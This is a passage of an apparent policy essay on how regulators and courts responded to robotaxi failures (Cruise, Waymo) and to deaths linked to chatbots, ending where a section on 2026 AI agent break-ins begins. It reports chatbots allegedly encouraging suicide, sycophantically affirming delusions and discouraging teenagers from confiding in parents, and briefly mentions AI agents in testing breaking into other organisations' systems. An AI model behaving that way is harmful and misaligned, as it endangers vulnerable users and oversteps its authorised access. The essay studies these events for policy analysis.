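DMV officials maintain that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing all of it, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer did not settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play the full video, but called this beside the point because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed weak leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found insufficient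 evidence that anyone had meant to mislead them.

That last finding deserves some suspicion. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators. Two employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". The legal scholar Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the report contains almost nothing about GM's own discussions, although Cruise disclosed the dragging to NHTSA in writing only at GM's urging. Smith argues that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

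Ten months after the report, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had agreed to resolve a criminal charge. Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. The charge concerned a written report, so Cruise's staff may still have been honest in the meetings, but it is hard to reconcile with an explanation of poor internet connections and miscommunication.

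Luu offers a less sinister explanation for some of the behaviour. He writes that Cruise's conduct was normal for a large technology company, and probably more open than most. If he is right, replacing a few executives would not be enough, because their successors would probably come from companies with the same habits.

### Penalties for the driving and for the disclosure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, on two grounds. The car's behaviour raised concern that other Cruise vehicles could not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise's omission of information had kept the DMV from judging that danger promptly. Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel. To recover its permits, it had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes and say why it had not shared complete data at first.

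Cruise then faced federal penalties. NHTSA found that two of the company's reports had omitted what happened after the impact. Cruise amended four reports to add missing details before it reached an agreement with NHTSA, known as a consent order. Products Liability Law Reporter summarises the order's terms, Claims Journal (2024) summarises the terms of the criminal agreement, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the amount of the CPUC settlement.

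| Action | Date | Terms | Response to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension | October 2023 | No driverless cars in California | Driving and disclosure |
| Recall | November 2023 | Software fix for 950 vehicles | Driving |
| CPUC settlement | 2024 | $112,500 | Disclosure |
| NHTSA consent order | September 2024 | $1.5 million, a plan to improve crash reporting and quarterly meetings for two years, with an optional third | Disclosure |
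| Deferred prosecution (a charge that prosecutors drop if the company keeps to the terms) | November 2024 | $500,000 and three years under the agreement | Disclosure |

These fines total about $2.1 million, all for disclosure failures. No agency in the table fined Cruise for dragging the woman. The recall required Cruise to correct the software, but Cruise had already changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

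The two grounds for the suspension, safety and misrepresentation, are harder to separate. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but let the cars run for 11 more days. It acted after a tense meeting on 16 October, when officials accused Cruise of misleading them. This suggests that Cruise's omission was decisive, although the DMV may also have needed the time to find out why the car had moved. The grounds are also connected, because a regulator that depends on a company's data cannot judge how safely its cars drive once it stops believing the data.

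According to Luu's notes, Cruise's safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet the day after the crash, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. Cars with the same fault kept driving around San Francisco for another three weeks. A franker first briefing might have let the DMV stop the cars much sooner.

Cruise paused driverless service everywhere within days of the suspension. Eleven people involved in the briefings left, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. It never regained its two driverless permits in California, according to a California State Assembly paper. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxis and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The suspension had made these problems worse, because Cruise had spent more than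 a year without driverless passengers while Waymo expanded.

### California's rules of 2026

In April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules for all driverless vehicles. Police can now give the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, since an ordinary ticket goes to a driver. Emergency officials can also declare an area closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that ignores a closed area may have its permit restricted, a milder penalty than losing it. The rules also include stricter permit conditions, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News.

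Only some of California's later demands on robotaxi companies can be traced to Cruise. The clearest are those that officials or Cruise itself put in writing during the case: the DMV's questions about missing data, NHTSA's plan for better crash reports, and Cruise's offer to give the CPUC more data on collisions and on cars that pull over after a fault. But these terms applied only to Cruise, and they had little left to apply to once GM gave up robotaxis.

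The 2026 rules cover every company but are less closely connected to the crash. The DMV links the closed areas to AB 1777, a 2024 state law, and these closures address a separate complaint that robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency crews. The broader reporting requirements come closest to addressing what Cruise did wrong, but the similar subject and later date do not prove that the crash prompted them. They would also have been reasonable because several companies' fleets were growing.

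The rules also loosened some controls, opening testing to heavy trucks, which California had not allowed before. In August, the Teamsters union (2026) announced a lawsuit to overturn the truck regulations, arguing that the DMV had not properly studied the danger or let the public take part.

### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineering directors acknowledged that collisions would be more severe on freeways than on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

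In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up when it reached the signs and flashing lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The recall notice described more than a dozen such entries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars returned to the freeways in July (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

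On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo halted freeway rides in every market the same day, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami, where the DMV had no authority.

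Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a problem Waymo was still working to fix the next day. The other covers intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished this fix on 6 November, before filing the recall, as it had done with its school-bus recall.

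The November incidents are strong evidence against the June remedy. Three cars entered the same closure, as one would expect of cars running the same faulty software. Outsiders still cannot calculate a failure rate, because they do not know how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. But Waymo had declared a defect, repaired it and decided for itself that the cars were ready, and the same kind of failure recurred within about four months. After the ban, Waymo also has to convince the DMV that the cars are ready.

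### A partial ban and a full suspension

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One crash with a serious injury | Repeated entries into work zones, with no reported injuries |
| Company's candour | Part of the grounds for suspension | Not among the reasons the DMV announced |
| Time to the order | 22 days | 6 days from the first November incident |
| Scope | Every driverless car in the state | Driverless cars on freeways |
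| Condition for lifting it | Correct the faults and explain the missing data | Show that corrective action works |

The Waymo ban more closely matches the known failure, a problem on freeways. Waymo carried 1.37 million passengers in California in September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, and a full suspension would have ended all such trips. A narrower order disrupts the company and its passengers less, so a regulator can impose it sooner and with less evidence. After the Tempe crash, Arizona had gone further than either California order by suspending Uber's testing even with a human at the wheel.

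California had tried a smaller limit on Cruise before the October crash. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Halving the fleet would reduce accidents, but each remaining car still had the fault that later caused the dragging. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways, by contrast, avoids the situation in which they had failed.

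A partial ban works only if the failure is confined to the conditions the ban covers. The recall over hand signals gives some reason to doubt that it is, because officers also direct traffic on city streets, where Waymo still operates, though the update may have fixed the problem. If similar failures continued there, the DMV would have grounds for a wider restriction. A partial ban did not suit Cruise's case, because a car might drive off with someone underneath it anywhere in the city, and the DMV no longer trusted the company to describe its own failures.

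### What the industry and the cities want

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called the DMV's director to argue against the suspension. He asked whether the state wanted to do this to the industry because of an accident a human had caused. His argument did not account for the Cruise car dragging the pedestrian 20 feet, for which no other driver was responsible.

Waymo has a stronger argument. It says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a ban sends some passengers back to human drivers. If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, moving a million miles of trips from Waymo to ordinary cars would add about two and a half. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some independent support. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal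 data found that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

These averages are weak evidence of how safely Waymo's cars handle closed freeway lanes. Waymo had carried passengers on California's freeways for only a year, with a pause in the middle, so most of its record comes from city streets. Crash rates also don't capture the danger when a car drives through a work zone without hitting anyone. The most plausible accident there is one that kills a road worker, and the DMV was right not to wait for that to happen.

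The industry accepts some permit requirements. Its trade association welcomed the April 2026 rules as a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment (California Insider). With a single state permit, companies also avoid negotiating with every city on a robotaxi's route.

City officials object that they cannot set the number of robotaxis or their hours. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides around the clock in San Francisco despite the city's opposition. Dave Cortese, a state senator from Santa Clara County, complained to Baron that Waymo was expanding with "as little local control as possible" and risking "the ultimate tragedy". The new emergency closures give local officials some power, but only over a particular area and only while an incident lasts.

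Cruise's briefings are the best evidence for the cities' case. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials understood on the first afternoon that the car had moved with a woman beneath it, but they had no authority to stop the fleet. The DMV did, but it learned of the movement later, from another government agency that the DMV's order did not name. This is a good reason to give cities a fast, direct way to report dangers to the DMV, but a weaker reason to give each city a veto, since a city that disliked robotaxis could use one against a company with a good record.

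## Lawsuits and laws after deaths linked to chatbots

Chatbot companies do not hold permits that a state could suspend, so families of users who have died have gone to court. Courts act only after the harm, but they can make a company hand over records that outsiders could not otherwise see. Neither of the two leading cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, has yet produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

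### How a private death becomes public evidence

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the family sets out its version of events. Complaints are normally public, and in chatbot cases they often quote conversations that relatives found after the death. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father told reporters that he had counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Because one side selects what a complaint quotes, readers cannot tell from it what the chatbot wrote in the other conversations.

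The company usually responds by asking the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. A ruling that lets the case continue is therefore not a finding that the chatbot did anything wrong.

If the case survives, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. A family can then learn what the company's tests showed and who decided to launch anyway. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that a company can face extensive discovery into its design decisions and risk assessments well before trial, even if it eventually wins on a point of law. Discovery can also be quick. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that ChatGPT had fed the delusions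 of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. A judge gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

Documents from discovery often stay confidential unless someone uses them in court. A trial makes many of them public and ends in a finding. A settlement pays the family sooner but usually leaves the cause undecided. Families can also use court filings outside the lawsuit. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after using Character.AI, attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss it to her written testimony for a Senate hearing in September 2025 (Garcia (2025)).

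### Claims and defences

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims. Two of them determine who can recover money. The wrongful death claim compensates the family for its loss, and the survival action covers claims that the dead person could have brought himself. The other five are versions of the four in this table.

| Claim | What the family must show | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design made the product unsafe; the family need not show that the company was careless | The chatbot is a service, or the complaint is really about its words |
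| Failure to warn | The company did not adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about | The warnings were adequate, or a better one would have changed nothing |
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care and was careless | It owed no such duty, or the user broke its rules |
| Deception | The company misled people about the product | Its statements were true, or too vague to mislead anyone |

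The Raines base their defective-design claim partly on the argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, explains. Four other families argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and that this breach itself proves negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that one of the four also alleges manslaughter. The argument based on the suicide law is difficult because the law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software or to a company that did not know of the conversation.

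Companies can also defend themselves with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies. Families also try to avoid it by suing over the product's design rather than particular messages.

Causation is likely to be the hardest issue at trial. Plaintiffs need not show that the chatbot was the only cause, but courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and hesitated to hold others responsible for it. The number of suicides among users cannot by itself establish causation. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If 10 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide each year for reasons unconnected with the chatbot, there would be more than 70,000 such deaths a year, and many of those people would have discussed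 their distress with it. The evidence must therefore come from each person's history and conversations.

The Habib complaint seems written with this in mind. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes Mathias as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and asserts that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the police file confirms this, the case will be stronger than one in which the user was already ill. In that kind of case, the family must show that the chatbot made things worse, and the company can reply that the user was in danger anyway.

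Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the federal case as a duplicate, because whether ChatGPT's design led to the killing and whether it led to the suicide are not necessarily the same question (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

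Users who survive may also have to show a physical injury. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims by gamblers who blamed a betting app's design for their addiction, holding that the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies that face such suits, presents this as a limit on chatbot cases too. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued OpenAI in October 2026, say months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis. California courts need not follow the New York decision, but if they did, plaintiffs whose injuries are purely psychological could lose before anyone examined the product.

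### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Garcia filed the first wrongful-death lawsuit in the United States against an AI company. Her son had formed an intense emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, and blamed the app's design for his death.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025, arguing that the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee barred every claim. It also argued that, even without that protection, product liability law does not cover services or "intangible content and ideas", and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company owed her son. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes these arguments and the court's response.

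On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Legal Newsline reported, but kept the claims for defective design and failure to warn. She also allowed claims against Google to proceed, which suggests that a technology supplier can face liability for someone else's chatbot.

Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that the app was a "product". K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the court treated it as one, while the defence lawyers writing for Mondaq say the question remained open. They disagree mostly about how much a preliminary ruling settles. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court regarded the app as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features. The ruling let her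 case continue, but the defendants could still have contested the app's status as a product later.

The parties in Garcia's suit had settled by January 2026, before the court considered the merits, so the court made no finding about why her son died. The suit did produce a public complaint, a preliminary ruling and a national debate.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Some reports made Conway's ruling on free speech sound broader than it was. Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models "are not speech", but in the passage it quotes, she wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she limited this to the present "stage" of the case. She also found that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's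 words. The company had lost its bid to end the case early but could have raised the free speech defence again.

Courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed songs, films or games for a death, including the suicides of minors, as the company's motion argued (AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*). If a novel about suicide is protected even when a reader imitates it, the company could ask why a chatbot that plays a fictional character should not be. Conway answered that resembling other media was not enough, and that the company had to explain *how* the chatbot was like them. At least one important difference is that a novel's author chooses its words and every reader gets the same ones, whereas nobody chose the words that Garcia's son received. The chatbot generated them in response to what he had just written.

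AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) holds that the ruling "misses the mark", and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. FIRE also notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement then removed the chance of a later appeal. The critics are right that the order leaves the main question unanswered. Because it is a trial judge's preliminary view, it also binds no other court.

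Other judges might avoid the question by reasoning as a judge did in a recent social media case. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The judge distinguished liability for content from liability for the platform's design features, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* calls the case an important preview for AI, although Meta expects to win on appeal.

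The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot because its output is words. A jury can judge some features without reading any particular message, such as whether the app checks ages, remembers intimate details for months, or alerts anyone when a child mentions suicide. Sycophancy is less clear because it comes from training, which is a design decision, but a jury can recognise it only in what the chatbot wrote. Families who focus their lawsuits on the first kind of feature will probably have less trouble with the First Amendment.

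### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and isolated him from the people who loved him.

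More families sued, and in November 2025 lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for one judge to manage the cases together. They argued that the cases involved the same version of the same product. They blamed its memory of personal details, its imitation of human empathy, its sycophancy and its constant availability. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and the bank that represents the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it.

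The court granted the request on 3 February 2026 and joined 12 cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also put them on hold until a new judge took over, so the Raines could not move to compel OpenAI to produce documents. The order made OpenAI's earlier, separate motion for a pause unnecessary. Coordination saves work and prevents contradictory rulings, but it reduced the lead the Raines had from filing the oldest case.

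The group of lawsuits has kept growing, and Microsoft is now a defendant too. At a hearing on 24 July, lawyers said the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation was still unresolved at the start of December 2026 and could last for years.

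Whether ChatGPT is a product could decide many of the cases at once. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review article. If the court agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims and have to prove carelessness or deception instead.

The coordinated cases were built mainly around GPT-4o, whose flattery OpenAI had partly reversed in April 2025. The Habib case, which his lawyers expect to join them, may need a different argument. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias began asking ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy in January 2026, and it led him towards nihilism over the next three months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so his last conversations were presumably with a newer model. If the account is accurate, the danger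 remained after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

### What the companies changed for minors

Each company announced safety measures on the day a family sued it. Their larger changes came later, but before any court had ruled on the cause of a death.

| Date | Lawsuits | Company changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces prevention resources the same day |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
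| August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes a post on its safeguards the same day |
| November 2025 | Seven plaintiffs ask for coordination of the ChatGPT cases | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Garcia has settled by this date | |
| February 2026 | The court coordinates 12 ChatGPT cases | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
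| October 2026 | Eight more states and the Habib family sue OpenAI | |

The timing suggests that lawsuits and their publicity put pressure on companies, but it doesn't show which changes the companies would have made anyway. Garcia had asked for a court order to alter how the chatbots worked, and Character.AI made a major change of that kind without one when it closed open-ended chat to minors.

That decision treated the deaths as a sign of a wider hazard, because it withdrew a whole kind of conversation from an age group instead of only blocking certain phrases or adding a warning. It hurts teenagers who used the chatbots harmlessly, for instance to write stories or rehearse a difficult talk with a parent. Some may also move to a service with weaker protections, which would make them less safe even as Character.AI's own figures improved.

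OpenAI has kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and relies on parental controls, age prediction (software that estimates whether a user is a minor) and a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that age prediction recognises 90% of minors but mistakes 10% of adults for minors. It would restrict 90 minors and 90 adults, and miss 10 minors. Adjusting the software to restrict fewer adults would make it miss more minors. Asking for proof of age would correct some of these mistakes, but users would have to hand over identity documents or similar data.

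The Habib family describes a problem that better age checks would not solve. They say ChatGPT had Mathias's correct age, 15. On 30 March 2026 he asked it directly about ending his life, and according to his parents it alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died. If so, the company had the right age but lacked an adequate response. A useful outside test would therefore have to check both whether the software identifies an account as a child's and what happens when that child describes a crisis gradually over several weeks, which is a much harder test than a single alarming message.

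His parents want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety. Their demand resembles the permit system for robotaxis, but there is no agreed standard for how safe a chatbot must be.

### The state suits of 2026

States can sue without waiting for a family to come forward. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, mainly claiming that the product was defective and that the company had failed to warn people. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts.

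The eight suits mostly concern deception. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Alleging deception avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. A family must connect the chatbot to a particular death, but a state can generally win penalties under consumer-protection law by showing that the company's claims were misleading.

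In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the states' examples of misleading claims include the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate efforts to identify which users are children. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents the same things.

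According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, the states are asking for:

- court orders that change how ChatGPT works
- civil penalties and damages
- deletion of data
- a ban on developing AI models that can improve themselves, except on certain conditions

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. The second point could be true and still not answer the suits, because a product can be safer than its competitors but less safe than its maker claims.

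The last request has little to do with teenagers. The states make it partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Consumer-protection law is a strange basis for restricting research on products that nobody has yet sold, though it is a natural way to challenge a misleading age rating. Judges may well grant the narrower requests and refuse this one.

The eight states coordinated, share the same outside lawyers and repeat long passages word for word in their complaints, so the lawsuits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. Together with Florida's lawsuit, though, they put similar claims before courts in nine states. One court might order OpenAI to verify ages while another found its existing checks sufficient. A company that could face conflicting orders has a reason to negotiate a single set of terms, as Meta did in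 August 2026 when it settled with states over teenagers' use of social media.

### Which chatbots a law should cover

Legislatures have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly. California has SB 243, and New York has its own rules. A statute can apply before anyone is hurt, and to companies that no family has sued. How well it protects users depends largely on how it defines a companion chatbot.

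A definition of a companion chatbot based on what the company designed would cover Character.AI, which sells conversation with characters, but it could miss a general assistant that some users treat as a confidant. For nearly three years, Mathias Habib used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, and nothing about that use would have marked it as a companion. A definition based on how people use a chatbot would cover his later conversations, but the company would have to monitor private chats to know when the law applied. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by making the main duties depend on the situation, so that any chatbot available to the public must respond properly when a user mentions suicide.

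How a law is enforced matters as much as what it covers. If only the state can sue, a company faces one enforcer with limited staff. If injured users can sue too, more violations will reach court and discovery will bring out more evidence. But companies may also bar teenagers from their services because that is the cheapest way to avoid liability.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to tell the police

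In the suicide cases, the person in danger was usually the user. A mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raised the separate question of what a company should do when a user may be a danger to others.

Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not telling the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026).

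The plaintiffs' theory resembles the rule that psychotherapists must, in some circumstances, warn the authorities when a patient credibly threatens violence. OpenAI told the court in November that it should not be held to that standard (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge threats and sees a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through what they type.

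Robert Diab argues against compulsory reporting in an opinion piece for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He says real intent is hard to recognise in a chat because people write violent fiction, vent and ask hypothetical questions. A company that faces penalties for missing a threat will report too much, which could overwhelm the police and make users afraid to speak openly. Some people have proposed an independent commission to review worrying cases before the police see them, but Diab objects that this would still require large-scale monitoring of private conversations. He also argues that more information might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because the police and mental-health services already knew a great deal about the shooter, including concerns about firearms. He prefers voluntary protocols and better crisis care.

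An example with invented numbers shows why Diab's worry about excessive reports is serious. Suppose that 700 of 700 million users are planning real violence, and that an automatic filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag 630 dangerous people and about 70,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. If trained staff then read the flagged conversations, dismissing 99% of the false alarms and keeping 90% of the true ones, 567 dangerous people and 700 harmless ones would remain. The police could investigate that list, and nearly half the people on it would be real threats.

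The case for a duty to report is therefore strongest when the duty applies after a human reviewer has found a credible threat. By then the company has already read the conversation, so telling the police is less of a further intrusion. Closing the account, which a company might otherwise consider enough, does not stop someone who already has a plan. Diab's point about the shooter's history can also support reporting. The police knew about the earlier concerns over firearms and OpenAI could not, so a report might have meant more to the police than the conversations did to OpenAI's staff. It is still unknown whether a report would have prevented the attack.

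Human review can fail too. The San Francisco woman who sued over her former boyfriend alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account. A staff member restored it the next day, although the complaint says his chats named people he was stalking. She says she reported him to OpenAI in November, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026)). OpenAI has said it suspended his account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. The two versions conflict, and the company's records should show which is right.

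If her version of events is correct, a duty to call the police would not have been enough, because the reviewer did not think the man was dangerous. A rule could also require companies to warn people a user names as targets, or to have a second person review any decision to restore an account closed for violence.

If a company becomes liable only once it has flagged someone, a reporting duty could also give it a reason to look less carefully. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, but they would then be ordering companies to watch private conversations, the result Diab most wants to avoid.

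## Which failures prompt government action: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Governments ignore most AI failures. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the public learned of several break-ins carried out mostly by AI agents. Few drew much reaction from American officials. The exception came when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This attack did less known harm than some earlier break-ins, so harm alone cannot explain the response.

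### Two accounts of how events change policy

In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He argued that a "focusing event" of this kind changes policy by mobilising groups. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so the industry involved has little chance to present its own version first. Groups that already wanted reform gain press coverage and allies, while their opponents try to play the event down. Much depends on whether groups are organised to use the event, as environmental groups are for oil spills but few groups are for hurricanes.

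In 1984, John Kingdon gave events a smaller role. He thought policy changes when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. The opportunity is usually brief. The ozone treaty of 1987 fits this account. Scientists had warned since 1974 that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer, but the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made the problem urgent. By then, a United Nations agency had set up a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell.

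The two accounts overlap, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 supports both. Environmental groups used the spill to demand action. Congress, which had already been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, passed a law 17 months after the spill. The accounts differ mainly in how they explain why some disasters don't lead to reform. Birkland would look for a missing or weak campaign, while Kingdon would look for a missing proposal or hostile politics.

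### What makes an AI failure persuasive

Writers on AI risk have proposed criteria for a warning that leads to effective action:

- It comes early enough for governments to respond.
- It is visible and sudden, so that people notice it together.
- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
- People attribute it to AI.
- It makes them want to restrain the technology, not buy more of it.
- A solution is available.

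Few events meet all six. If someone started a pandemic with AI's help, the harm would be visible, but investigators might never establish that AI played a part. After a cyberattack, companies may buy more AI to defend themselves.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that people take an event as a warning only if they already understand what it means. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore concludes that campaigners have to educate people before a disaster rather than rely on the disaster to do it.

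Her argument is hard to reconcile with the criterion of surprise. People may react little to a danger they have heard about for years, but they may also fail to recognise one that is new to them. Officials might be most persuaded by an event they had heard predicted but had not believed would happen.

### Espionage, Mexico and Hugging Face

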